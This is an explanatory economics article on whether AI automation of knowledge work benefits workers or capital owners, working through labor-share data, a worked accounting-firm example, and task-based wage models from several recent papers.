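# Who gains when AI automates knowledge work: workers or the owners of capital

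## How the gains from automation can reach workers or owners

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people used to do. Artificial intelligence (AI) extends it further into knowledge work, which is paid work whose main product is information, analysis, advice, text or code. Lawyers, programmers, accountants, analysts and office clerks do knowledge work. Older software could take over only the parts of these jobs that someone could write down as fixed rules, such as adding up a ledger. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, the economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) explain that because AI systems learn from examples, they can also take part in work that calls for judgment.

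When AI does a job for less than it cost to employ a person, someone gains the difference. Economists distinguish between labor income, which workers receive as wages and benefits, and capital income, which owners receive as profits, dividends, interest and rent. The labor share is workers' total compensation in a period divided by the value of what the economy produced in that period. In the United States it fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest figure since the series began in 1947 (Fortune, 2026).

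The real wage is pay measured by what it can buy, so it can stay flat while paychecks grow. In that same quarter, American workers' compensation rose 2.6%, but oil had pushed up prices, and the economist Gregory Daco told Fortune that in real terms the change was "flat to slight contraction."

The labor share is an imperfect measure. A chief executive's salary counts as labor income just as a cleaner's does, so the share does not measure inequality among workers, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the US labor share* points out. Its level also depends on whether output includes the money businesses must spend replacing worn-out equipment. Subtracting that money raises the US share by about ten percentage points, the economist Justin Wolfers calculates in his newsletter, Platypus Economics. People who run their own businesses earn a mixture of pay and profit that nobody can separate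 exactly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that they earn the same per hour as employees in their sector and counts that much as labor income. This matters for knowledge work because the partners in many law and accounting firms are both owners and workers.

### An accounting firm replaces its clerks

A hypothetical accounting firm collects $1,000,000 a year in client fees and spends $200,000 on rent, software and other purchases. It pays five accountants $100,000 each and two clerks $50,000 each, which leaves $200,000 in profit for its owners, who do not work there. The firm's value added, which is its fees minus its purchases from other businesses, is $800,000. Workers receive $600,000 of that, so the firm's labor share is 75%.

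The firm now buys an AI service for $10,000 a year to do the clerks' work, such as entering invoices and matching receipts to bank statements, and lets both clerks go. If the results are as good as before and take up none of the accountants' time, the firm saves $90,000 a year, because the clerical work used to cost $100,000. In practice, somebody has to check the results, which costs money.

If nothing else changes, the owners keep the whole saving and their profit rises to $290,000. The accountants might instead bargain for it and each get a raise of $18,000, or the firm might pass it all to clients by cutting its fees by 9%. The firm would still gain if the AI service cost $99,000, so a supplier with no rivals could raise its price nearly that far and take almost all of the saving.

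If the state taxes pay and profits alike at 20%, it collects $18,000 of the owners' extra $90,000 but loses the $20,000 it used to collect on the clerks' pay. Its revenue falls further if it taxes profits at a lower rate than pay.

Most firms would split the gain. If clients get $30,000 through a 3% fee cut and the accountants get $25,000, a raise of $5,000 each, profit before tax rises by $35,000. The state takes $7,000 of that and the owners keep $28,000.

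| Who gets the $90,000 | Pay per accountant | Profit before tax | Client fees | Firm's labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet (before AI) | $100,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | 75% |
| Owners | $100,000 | $290,000 | $1,000,000 | 63% |
| Accountants | $118,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | 75% |
| Clients | $100,000 | $200,000 | $910,000 | 71% |
| AI supplier, by charging $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | 71% |
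| A mixture | $105,000 | $235,000 | $970,000 | 69% |

According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), a company whose work has become more productive can raise pay or shorten hours, expand output and employment, or cut staff and retain the surplus. An accounting firm with plenty of potential clients might keep its clerks, move them to other duties, and take on more business.

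The clerks don't appear in the table after the first row. Together they have lost $100,000, which equals the $90,000 saving plus the $10,000 that now goes to the AI supplier. The country is no richer yet, because the clients have the same accounts as before and the clerks' lost pay has gone to other people. Output grows when the clerks produce something else. If each finds a job at $45,000, and that pay reflects what they add, the economy gains about $90,000 worth of goods and services, less whatever the AI's chips and electricity could have produced elsewhere. Much of the benefit from automation therefore depends on how quickly displaced workers find new work and what kind of work it is.

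### What decides the split

Competition among accounting firms pushes the saving toward clients. The first firm to buy the AI service can hold its fees steady and keep the saving as profit. Once several firms have the service, any of them can win clients by charging 5% less and still make more than before. Fees then fall toward the new, lower cost. This may take years if clients dislike changing accountants, and it may not happen at all in a town with one firm.

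Who gains also depends on competition among AI suppliers. In a July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) described two extremes. In one, AI becomes a cheap commodity that start-ups and small businesses can all afford. In the other, a few AI firms dominate and the returns go mainly to their owners. Barr thinks competition spreads the gains but would not reduce inequality by itself, because labor and capital markets also affect who gets the money.

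How much the remaining staff get depends on their bargaining power. Wolfers argues that workers get a larger share when jobs are plentiful, unions are strong or businesses are competing hard for staff. The accountants in the example can insist on a raise if the firm across the street is hiring, but on much less if they suspect that next year's AI will do their work too. Wolfers similarly argues that an employer who can credibly threaten to move a factory abroad may win a wage concession without moving it. By the same reasoning, AI could hold down pay in jobs it never takes over.

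Statisticians measure the labor share before tax, so if the state spent its $7,000 on retraining the clerks, or gave it to them, the clerks would be better off but the labor share would not change.

### Wages, the labor share and living standards

The question of whether workers gain from AI can mean whether wages rise, whether labor's share of income rises, or whether living standards rise. The answers can differ, as the mixed split shows.

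The accountants' wages rise by 5%, but the firm's labor share falls from 75% to 69% because total payroll shrinks while the owners' income grows. The change in wages also depends on which workers are counted. If the two clerks find jobs paying $45,000, average pay among the original seven workers rises 2.5% to about $87,900, even though the clerks take a 10% pay cut.

The same arithmetic holds for a whole economy. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, write the average wage as the labor share multiplied by output per unit of labor:

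wage = labor share × (output ÷ labor)

If the labor share falls from 60% to 55% while output per worker rises by 20%, the average wage rises by 10%, because 0.55 × 1.20 = 0.66, a tenth more than 0.60. If output per worker rises by only 5%, the wage falls by nearly 4%. With this drop in the labor share, output per worker must rise by about 9% to keep the average wage unchanged. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models AI as a form of capital and, under its preferred settings, also finds that AI raises wages while lowering the labor share, because output grows faster than pay.

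Living standards depend on how much a household can consume, which depends on prices as well as its income from wages, dividends and government benefits. One of the clerks, whose pay has dropped from $50,000 to $45,000, used to spend $1,000 a year on tax preparation and legal paperwork. AI has halved the price of both, saving her $500 a year, a tenth of what she lost in pay. These services made up only 2% of her budget, so halving their price lowers her overall cost of living by about 1%, and her real wage is still down by roughly 9%. Lower prices alone would make up her loss only if everything she buys became 10% cheaper.

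She may also be a shareholder. If her retirement fund owns a small stake in the AI supplier and pays her an extra $100 a year, she has lost $5,000 as a worker and gained $600 in her other two roles. One of the accountants, with the same fund and the same bills, gains in all three roles. Whether a person gains therefore depends on their mix of roles, and for most people one role dominates. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) summarizes a November speech in which Barr said that middle-class households depend mainly on paychecks, while wealthy ones receive much of their income from investments and business profits.

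### The case that owners gain and the case that nearly everyone does

One position holds that automation moves income from workers to owners, because a machine's owner keeps the income it produces and pays it no wages. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) gives the example of car factories, where robots now do most of the work that scores of people once did by hand, and more of the return from selling a car goes to the company's shareholders. If software can do the same in offices, the profits will mostly go to people other than those who lose pay, since the top tenth of American families receive roughly four-fifths of capital income.

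Those who hold this view also doubt that productivity growth will help workers by itself. "Productivity growth protects margins, not income," Daco wrote in a note that Fortune quoted. But he credits the recent productivity gains mostly to a decade of older automation, cost-cutting and capital spending, so his evidence is not yet about AI.

The opposing argument is that automation makes expert work cheaper for customers and raises total output. People who could never afford an expert can then get the same work done. Acemoglu and his coauthors grant this point, even though they expect automation to devalue the skills from which many workers make a living. Driving a car, managing investments and measuring one's own blood sugar all required expertise in the recent past, and automation has made them cheap and nearly effortless. Barr imagines AI doing the same for tutoring, coaching and programming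 help, which would let people build skills once reserved for those with exceptional education, wealth or mentors. In his November speech, he said small businesses could also thrive on cheap access to skills and information, as Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reported. As for total output, American workers receive a smaller share of it than they did 30 years ago. Wolfers thinks this decline matters enormously, but he agrees that workers are better off on average because output has grown.

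The two sides are partly answering different questions, so both can be right about the same technology. A falling labor share is good evidence that owners are gaining relative to workers, but it doesn't show whether workers are getting poorer. Cheaper services are good evidence that customers benefit, though pay may not have kept up. Barr says the internet, for example, broadly raised living standards but probably also widened inequality, because it helped people in information-intensive jobs more than, say, construction workers.

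Researchers disagree about whether output grows enough, and reaches enough people, to make up for workers' smaller share of it. In the most direct estimate, Autor and Kausik use US data from 1954 to 2019 to calculate that the falling labor share accounted for about 16% of the growth in real wages. They also estimate that a further fall caused by automation would raise the average wage in all twelve industrialized countries they studied. These results concern averages, rely on data that end before the current generation of AI, and assume a competitive economy. If the labor share is falling because a few companies have gained the power to charge more or pay less, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall too.

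## How automating a task changes wages and the labor share

AI can take over some of the tasks in a job and leave the rest to a person. At the hypothetical accounting firm, for example, software could enter the invoices while an accountant still explains the tax return to the client. Economists who study automation therefore often analyze production one task at a time. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Modeling Automation*, present a compact model of this kind. Machines can do some tasks but not others, and businesses use whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine, for the tasks both can do. As automation advances, machines can do more of the tasks.

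Automating a task changes the demand for labor in two ways. The displacement effect is the loss of labor demand when a machine takes over a task people did, such as entering invoices. The productivity effect is the rise in output, and so in demand for the remaining human tasks, when a task becomes cheaper. Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, describe how the productivity effect reaches workers in other industries. When automation lowers prices, customers spend the savings on other goods and services, which creates jobs producing them.

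Technology can also create new tasks for people, such as computer-assisted design and new programming and customer service functions (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025, *Tasks At Work*). In their model, new tasks raise both wages and the labor share, so the outcome for workers depends partly on whether new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones. New tasks may not have kept up in recent decades. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, attribute three decades of slower employment growth to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker creation of new tasks, and slower productivity growth.

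### A formula for the wage

In the simplest version of the model, every task matters equally, and a unit of capital does as much of a task as a unit of labor. Let K be the amount of capital, L the amount of labor and a the fraction of tasks that machines do. Each automated task then gets K/a units of capital and each human task gets L/(1 − a) units of labor. Total output, Y, is

Y = (K/a)^a × (L/(1 − a))^(1 − a)

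In this version, businesses spend the same amount on every task. Workers do a fraction 1 − a of the tasks, so the labor share of income is also 1 − a, however good the machines are. If the share of tasks done by machines rises from 40% to 41%, the labor share falls from 60% to 59%.

The wage, w, is labor's share of output divided by the number of workers, or (1 − a)Y/L. The cost of using a unit of capital, r, is similarly aY/K. Dividing one by the other gives

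w/r = (K/a) ÷ (L/(1 − a))

This ratio is the cost of doing a task with labor divided by the cost of doing it with capital. When machines do the task instead of workers, the amount done is multiplied by the same ratio, because businesses use more of a task when it costs less.

Now suppose machines take over a few more tasks. Output of those tasks rises by a factor of w/r. The machines have to spread themselves more thinly over all their tasks, while the workers can concentrate on fewer, but these two side effects cancel out. For each unit of extra automation, the proportional changes are

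change in output = ln(w/r)

change in wage = ln(w/r) − 1/(1 − a)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The first term in the wage formula is the productivity effect. The second is the displacement effect, and it comes entirely from the falling labor share: when workers lose one percentage point out of 60, they lose 1.67% of their income.

If AI does a task for half of what a worker costs, the productivity effect is ln(2), or 0.69. Automating one more task in every hundred then raises output by 0.7% but lowers the wage by 1.0%, because the displacement effect, 1.67, is larger than the productivity effect by about 1.0. If AI does the task for a twentieth of what a worker costs, output rises by 3.0% and the wage by 1.3%. The two effects balance when labor costs about 5.3 times as much as AI.

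A business will automate to save even 1%, so firms will buy many technologies that lower wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these "so-so" technologies, which are productive enough to adopt but not much cheaper than the people they replace. On this argument, workers have more to fear from a chatbot that slightly undercuts a call center than from one that does the same work at a small fraction of the cost. It is therefore important to measure the price of AI relative to, say, a freelancer's fee for the same job.

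Machines are much better at some tasks than at others. Acemoglu and Restrepo allow for this by multiplying output by another term, which combines the productivity of people and machines at each task. The wage formula still holds, but it uses the cost ratio for the newly automated task. AI could be 20 times cheaper than a clerk at data entry even if most older machines cost only slightly less than the workers they replaced.

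Acemoglu and Restrepo also consider economies in which businesses cannot easily substitute one task for another. In one numerical example, people and machines are equally good at every task, and automation lowers the wage whenever the capital stock is worth between 2 and 6.5 times annual output, a range that includes the US figure of about three. They chose this example to show that wages can fall under realistic conditions, not to forecast wages.

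### Better machines and better tools

In many earlier models, automation could not lower wages because it was treated as better or cheaper capital, which makes workers more productive. Its effect on the labor share depended on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily production can switch between labor and capital. Cheaper or more plentiful capital lowers the labor share if the elasticity is above 1 and raises it if the elasticity is below 1. Most estimates lie between 0.5 and 1, so under these models automation should raise the labor share. In the task model, automation lowers the labor share whatever the elasticity, because people do fewer of the tasks.

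The older reasoning still applies to tasks that machines already do. Once AI does the bookkeeping, making it cheaper doesn't displace any more clerks. In the simplest version of the task model, making all existing machines 10% more productive raises output and the average wage by about 4% and leaves the labor share unchanged. AI could therefore reduce wages when it first takes over a task and raise them as it improves at that task.

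Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo show that AI can cut workers' pay even when it helps them with their tasks instead of replacing them. Their example is a better drill, which makes workers more productive only at drilling. If customers want hardly any more drilling than before, businesses need fewer hours of it. Lawyers who can draft contracts twice as fast would face the same problem if their clients did not want many more contracts. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore object to calling every technology that works alongside people "augmenting," because the term suggests that wages are sure to rise.

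### When capital has time to grow

The wage formula above holds the amount of capital fixed. But automation makes capital more profitable, because firms want machines for more tasks. Automating one more task in a hundred raises the return on capital by about 3.2% when AI costs half as much as a worker, and by 5.5% when it costs a twentieth as much. Investors respond by building more machines, including data centers, and in most models they continue until the return is back to normal.

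This extra capital changes the result for wages. Competition keeps prices equal to costs, and once capital is back at its old price, the newly automated task has made production cheaper. Firms can then afford to pay more for workers, and they bid against each other until higher wages have used up the saving. With AI at half the cost, the saving is 0.69% of total costs. Since wages make up only 60% of costs, they can rise by 0.69 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.2%. In general,

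change in wage = ln(w/r) ÷ (1 − a)

This is positive whenever AI is cheaper than the worker. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), Bastani, Graetz and colleagues derive the same formula in a model of AI's effect on European economies.

The table shows what happens when machines go from doing 40% of tasks to 41%. The labor share falls from 60% to 59% in every row.

| Cost of AI for a task that costs $100 by hand | Output, capital fixed | Average wage, capital fixed | Output, after capital grows | Average wage, after capital grows |
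|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | +0.2% | −1.4% | +2.0% | +0.4% |
| $50 | +0.7% | −1.0% | +2.8% | +1.2% |
| $19 | +1.7% | 0% | +4.4% | +2.8% |
| $5 | +3.0% | +1.3% | +6.7% | +5.0% |

Even after capital grows, wages rise by less than output. Owners receive the difference, but they have also had to pay for the new machines. In the $50 row, the capital stock must grow by about 5.3% before its return is back to normal.

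The $80 row uses the 20% saving that Bastani and colleagues assume for each newly automated task. They too find that a saving this small raises wages if investors supply as much capital as firms want at an unchanged return, and lowers them if the capital stock is fixed.

Caselli and Manning reach a similar conclusion without specifying which tasks the technology changes. They prove that new technology raises the average real wage under four conditions: doubling all inputs doubles output, markets are competitive, the interest rate stays constant, and investment goods such as machines do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. They reason that if capital earns only its normal return, the rest of the gain must go to labor, because labor is the only input that nobody can produce more of.

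That last point fails if something else is also scarce. Caselli and Manning give the example of a rare earth needed to make robots. Its owners could collect the gains instead of workers. Electricity or advanced chips might be similarly scarce for AI, at least for some years. The argument also fails if machines can do everything people do, because labor is then no longer scarce. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, wages fall only if AI can substitute for labor far more easily than standard estimates suggest.

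More capital may also lead to more automation, but the table holds the share of tasks done by machines at 41% as the capital stock grows. *Capital and Wages* describes conditions under which a larger capital stock lowers wages because it prompts firms to automate further. In one of its models, an increase in saving first reduces the wage and then slows its growth.

Caselli and Manning, like Bastani and colleagues, compare an economy before the change with one in which capital has adjusted. They don't model how long that adjustment takes. Workers could spend years with the lower wages in the table's third column before they reach the higher ones in its last.

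### The labor share at which wages are highest

If a falling labor share sometimes raises wages and sometimes lowers them, there may be a share at which wages are highest. Autor and Kausik study this share. Workers would earn nothing if the labor share were zero, and at 100% they would receive all the income, but output would be low because machines would contribute nothing. Under fairly general conditions, the wage peaks in between.

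Autor and Kausik prove that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the location of this peak depends only on capital per worker. This is because doubling both workers and machines leaves output per worker unchanged. For a given technology, output per worker then depends only on capital per worker and the labor share. If capital per worker is fixed, only the labor share can change the wage.

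In the simplest task model, the average wage peaks at the break-even point calculated above. With a labor share of 60% and labor 5.3 times as expensive as capital, a little more or less automation leaves the wage unchanged. If the economy had twice as much capital per worker, the wage would peak at a labor share of about 51%, because there would be enough machines to do more tasks well. Automation lowers labor's share in either case, but it raises the average wage if that share is above the wage-maximizing level and lowers it if the share is below.

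Autor and Kausik fitted a production function to data on output, hours, capital and productivity to find out which side of the peak real economies are on. The data for Japan, the United Kingdom and nine European Union countries start only in 1995, four decades later than the US data. They estimate that automation would raise the average wage in all twelve countries, which means that each has a labor share above the level at which its average wage peaks. The potential gain is smallest in Italy and largest in Denmark. In the United States, a 1% fall in the labor share, such as from 60% to 59.4%, would raise the average wage by 2.4%.

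The US labor share fell by about 0.1% a year over the 65 years of data, which at that rate added roughly 0.24% a year to wages, or an estimated 16% of US real wage growth. Most of the rest came from higher productivity and more capital. In the other eleven countries taken together, the labor share rose slightly, which held wage growth back by an estimated 6%.

These estimates depend on the units in which one measures capital per worker. When the elasticity of substitution is 1, Autor and Kausik's formula for the percentage wage gain from a 1% fall in the labor share simplifies to

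gain = labor share × ln(k) − 1

where k is capital per hour of work. Their US estimate of the elasticity is 0.92, so the simplified formula is a good guide to what they calculate. With a labor share of 0.6 and, say, $150 of capital per hour worked, ln(150) is about 5.0 and the wage gain is 2.0%. But if one counts the same capital in thousands of dollars, k becomes 0.15 and its logarithm is −1.9. The formula then gives a wage loss of 2.1%, although nothing about the economy has changed. Refitting the production function in the new units would change the numbers again, but it would not in general remove the discrepancy.

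The simplest task model, with capital fixed, leads to the same formula except that ln(w/r) replaces ln(k). That version doesn't depend on the choice of units, because w/r compares the costs of doing the same task in two ways. Under this formula, the US estimate that a 1% fall in the labor share raises wages by 2.4% would require labor to cost nearly 300 times as much as capital for the newly automated tasks. A ratio of 11 would be enough if capital could grow in response, but Autor and Kausik count capital growth separately. It is hard to believe that the machines that businesses bought between 1954 and 2019 were typically 300 times cheaper than the people they replaced.

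This objection does not affect their theorem, because whether a peak exists and what determines it do not depend on the choice of units. But the 16% figure and the claim that all twelve countries are above the peak are much less certain.

### When workers cannot easily change jobs

The wage in all these formulas is an average, and the simplest model has only one kind of worker. In that model, a clerk whose task is automated moves immediately into the remaining work at the going wage. In reality, a clerk needs time to train as an accountant.

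Caselli and Manning show that, under the same assumptions about returns, interest and competition, all workers gain from new technology if they can move freely between occupations. Pay gaps would then reflect only differences in training and in how unpleasant the work is, so all wages would rise or fall together. They think free movement is a reasonable long-run approximation, because employment in different occupations has changed enormously while relative wages have changed fairly little. The assumption fits a student choosing a career better than a 55-year-old clerk. They accept that if workers can't move freely, most could lose even as the average wage rises.

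Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo divided US workers into 500 groups by education, age, gender, race and whether they were born in the US, and compared their pay in 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12% relative to other groups, and its members worked 8.2% fewer hours per person. When a group gained 10% more new tasks, its relative wages rose by 8.5% and its hours per person by 26%. Depending on the specification, automation and new tasks together account for 67% to 84% of the differences in wage changes between groups.

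These comparisons alone show who fell behind, but not whether anyone became poorer, because they leave out any productivity gain that raised everyone's pay. A group that fell 12% behind the average while average pay rose by 5% would end up nearly 8% worse off than it started. The comparisons also leave out what Acemoglu and colleagues call ripple effects. Displaced clerks apply for other jobs they can do, such as reception work, which holds down pay for people whose tasks have not been automated.

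### When markets are not competitive

Some jobs pay more than their workers could earn elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue that automation tends to target these jobs, because high pay gives employers more reason to replace people. The workers then lose the extra pay and also face lower demand for their work.

This can also shrink the productivity effect. In the earlier example, each clerk earned $50,000 and could have earned $45,000 in another job. If AI could do one clerk's work for $47,000, the firm would save $3,000 a year by replacing her, but she would earn $5,000 less in the other job. If pay elsewhere reflects what she would produce there, the economy as a whole would be $2,000 poorer, because it would use $47,000 worth of computing to free up $45,000 worth of work.

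Businesses may also be able to keep prices above costs. Caselli and Manning find that their results still hold if the markup, the percentage a firm adds to its costs when setting prices, stays constant. But wages can fall if new technology helps firms raise the markup. When AI costs half as much as a worker and capital has time to grow, the average wage rises by 1.2% because competition forces firms to pass on the whole cost saving. If firms could raise their prices by 0.7% relative to their costs, they would keep that saving as profit and workers would gain nothing.

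## What happens to pay when AI can do nearly all of a job

Once AI can do a task, the cost of using it limits what an employer will pay a person for the same result. If AI can do an hour of a clerk's work for $2 of computing, no employer needs to pay a clerk more than $2 for it. The limit is higher if AI makes more mistakes than the clerk. If checking the AI's work takes $6 worth of someone's time, and the clerk's work needs no checking, the clerk can still earn up to $8.

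Where people and AI do the same work side by side, the cost of using AI sets people's pay as well as capping it. As long as firms are paying $2 to have AI do some of the work, a clerk who would do the same work for $1.50 saves them money, so they compete to hire her until her pay reaches $2.

Most people can do more than one task, so they can move to work that is more expensive for AI to do. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) therefore caps a worker's pay at the cost of reproducing whichever of their tasks takes the most computing. AI might do an hour's worth of a lawyer's document review for $2, while reproducing an hour of her work in court costs $300. Her pay can then be at most $300 an hour, but it may be much lower, because thousands of other lawyers are also leaving document review and there are only so many court cases.

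### What raises the ceiling

When computing is scarce, employers have to outbid other users for it, which raises the ceiling on pay. If drug companies will pay $20 for the computing that does an hour of clerical work, the clerk's ceiling rises from $2 to $20. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers could perform about 10^21, a 2023 figure. That would be enough to imitate 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But AI could replace far more workers than that, because computing capacity has grown since 2023 and filling in a tax form doesn't require imitating a whole brain.

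The ceiling also does not apply to tasks that AI cannot do. Suppose an accountant charges $500 for a tax return that takes ten hours, or $50 an hour. AI takes over nine of those hours at $2 each, but clients still need one hour with her. If the fee stayed at $500, she would earn $482 for that hour. But every accountant can now handle ten times as many returns, so competition for clients lowers the fee. A fee of $68 would cover $18 for AI and her old pay of $50 an hour. If that price attracted ten times as many clients, every accountant could keep working at the old rate. If the fee had to fall to $40 to attract that many, she would earn only $22 an hour.

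Finally, some customers prefer to deal with a person. If a client will pay $40 extra for an hour with a human therapist, the therapist can earn up to $40 more than an hour with the AI costs.

In these examples, AI's work is interchangeable with a person's except where customers prefer a human. The elasticity of substitution between them is therefore infinite, and pay for a shared task falls dollar for dollar with the cost of AI. With a lower elasticity, firms still want some human work alongside the AI, and cheaper AI can raise pay. For example, if businesses always spend two-thirds of their budget on workers and AI and the rest on buildings and other equipment, and the number of workers and amount of equipment stay fixed, more AI lowers wages when the elasticity is above 3 and raises them when it is below 3. The standard estimates in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* fall below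 the threshold, but they mostly describe older machines and may be a poor guide to AI that can do nearly all of a job.

### Who gains when AI competes with only some workers

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) divides workers into three groups. Substitutable workers do tasks that AI can also do, such as customer service, routine coding, legal clerking and translation. AI builders, such as machine learning engineers and software architects, can make AI or work elsewhere in the economy. Everyone else, including nurses, teachers and many managers, does work that AI does not replace but can make more productive.

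The model's main departure from earlier ones is that people have to build the AI, so its price depends on their wages. In the simplest version, only AI builders make it. If an hour of their work produces enough AI to do A hours of substitutable work, then AI costs 1/A of a builder's wage for each hour it replaces. Substitutable workers have to match that price:

substitutable wage = AI builder's wage ÷ A

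The table applies Jackson and Kanik's formulas to one of their examples, in which the three groups are the same size and start with equal pay. Firms begin to use AI when A passes 1.

| Hours of work replaced by one hour of AI building (A) | GDP | Substitutable workers' pay | AI builders' pay | Everyone else's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +4% | −31% | +39% | +4% |
| 4 | +16% | −54% | +86% | +16% |
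| 10 | +45% | −74% | +163% | +45% |

Nurses and teachers receive a constant share of GDP in this model, so their pay grows at the same rate as the economy. AI builders gain more because AI companies bid them away from other employers. Substitutable workers' pay falls, even though all of them still have jobs. In the first row, their loss equals about 10% of original GDP, while GDP grows by 4%, so most of what AI builders gain comes out of other people's pay.

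Retraining clerks as engineers would not narrow the gap between their wages, because the ratio of the two wages depends only on how productive engineers are at building AI. More engineers would build more AI, which would compete with the remaining clerks. The clerks who retrain would still gain, because engineers earn more.

Workers whom AI can replace do better if some of them can help make AI, for example by checking its output. Their pay then falls only until AI has taken over all their old tasks, after which it grows with GDP. If none can help make AI, their pay keeps falling as AI improves.

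These results assume that AI is a perfect substitute for one group of workers. The model also leaves out data centers and all other capital. When AI companies compete, all income in the model goes to workers, so it can show which workers gain but not whether owners gain at workers' expense. Jackson and Kanik note that if AI needs scarce computing, energy or land, the owners of those inputs will receive part of the gain. In practice, some of the gains listed for AI builders in the table would go to the owners of chips and data centers.

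### What changes if one company supplies the AI

A monopoly supplier makes less AI and charges more for it than competing suppliers would. This partly protects workers AI can replace, because their pay equals the price of AI. It also lowers total output and demand for AI builders.

To study this, Jackson and Kanik leave out nurses, teachers and the rest of the third group. In their example with two equal groups and A set to 2, competition among AI companies raises GDP by 6.1%, lowers substitutable workers' pay by 29% and raises AI builders' pay by 41%. Solving the same example for a monopoly gives a 4.5% rise in GDP, a 16% fall in substitutable workers' pay and a 19% rise in AI builders' pay. The rest of the income, about 3% of GDP, is the monopolist's profit.

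Taxing this profit and giving the money to the people whose pay has fallen would not, at first, make up for their losses. When A is 2, the entire profit would cover only a little over a third of what substitutable workers have lost. Profit is the margin on each unit of AI multiplied by the amount sold, and both are small when AI has only just become cheaper than people. But the pay cut affects every substitutable worker, including those whose tasks AI has not yet taken. In Jackson and Kanik's simulation, profit equals the lost pay only when A reaches about 5.9.

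A tax on AI builders' pay could cover the loss from the start, because total wages rise throughout the transition. With competing AI companies and the same two groups, the tax rate needed to keep substitutable workers at their original pay peaks at 25%, when A is 4. It falls to 9% when A is 100, because builders' pay has grown so much. For both groups to gain equally, the rate must keep rising, from 37.5% when A is 4 to nearly 50% when A is 100.

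These rates are probably too low, because Jackson and Kanik assume that everyone works the same hours however much they are taxed. If the tax led AI builders to work less or move abroad, the state would have less to redistribute.

### When AI can do everything

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do all the work people do. Restrepo assumes that AGI arrives, so any job can be done with enough computing power, and that computing power then grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which economic growth depends on, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to increase for the economy to keep growing. Producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science are bottleneck work. Supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

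Restrepo proves that AI will eventually do all the bottleneck work, either alone or alongside people. If AI did only some of it, output of those tasks would grow faster than output of the tasks left to people, which would then limit total output. Moving computing power to the human tasks would therefore be profitable. People might still be the only ones doing some supplementary work, but only because it pays too little for AI to be worth using.

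If all work is bottleneck work, the economy ends up with a simple production formula:

output = value of a unit of computing × (computing capacity + human work measured in computing)

Restrepo measures human work by how much computing it saves. If the workforce saves 100 units of computing and computers supply another 100, workers earn half of all income. If computers instead supply 9,900 units, output is 50 times as large and workers earn only 1% of it, but their wages are unchanged. Restrepo therefore predicts that labor's share of income will approach zero, but not that wages will.

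He also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If they were lower, a representative group of workers could set up their own economy without AI and earn their old wages there. The group has to be representative because a town of former clerks would have no farmers or doctors. The argument therefore applies only to workers as a whole, and pay in some occupations could still fall.

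The separate economy would also need land, energy and materials. If AI companies bid up the prices of these, workers could no longer afford to live as they used to, and Restrepo accepts that his argument about wages would then fail. He still expects the combined income from wages and scarce resources such as land to rise, but workers who own none of those resources could be worse off.

A common reply to fears about AGI is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Even a country that is better at producing everything gains by importing the goods in which its advantage is smallest. *What will remain for people to do* argues on this basis that some paid work would survive even if machines were better at every task. That may be true, but *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that the principle doesn't guarantee enough jobs, or pay that people can live on. Horses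 still have some work as entertainment, but there are far fewer of them than before cars.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines how wages depend on the complexity of human tasks, assuming that machines take over simpler tasks first. In this model, wages can rise forever if there are always enough complex tasks left. If there is a limit to the complexity of human tasks, wages collapse when machines reach it. Wages can also fall before then if automation frees workers faster than the economy builds the capital they need to be productive elsewhere.

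Restrepo finds a similar drop for individual occupations. Before AI can do someone's last task, that person may earn a great deal, because the rest of the economy can't grow without it. Once AI can do the task, pay falls to the cost of the computing required. Pay falls suddenly if computing is plentiful and the only obstacle is working out how to automate the task. If computing is the obstacle, firms wait until it is cheap enough, and pay adjusts gradually. A radiologist would therefore have more warning if AI could already read scans but cost too much to use than if AI couldn't read them until a sudden breakthrough.

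### Could owners end up with nearly all income?

If most income went to capital, its distribution would depend on who owned the capital. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right once AI and robots can replace all labor.

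Trammell and Patel's argument depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, which measures how easily one can replace the other. When people have to operate the machines, each extra machine earns less, just as a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. The people who can use the machines earn more, so accumulation by the rich eventually helps workers. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been highly substitutable for labor in the United States. But robots that can build and run other robots need no additional workers, so they expect the elasticity to rise above 1 and the owners' share of income to grow as capital accumulates.

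Many people own very little of this capital. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half of Americans hold roughly half their wealth in real estate, and an ordinary house does not become more productive when AI improves.

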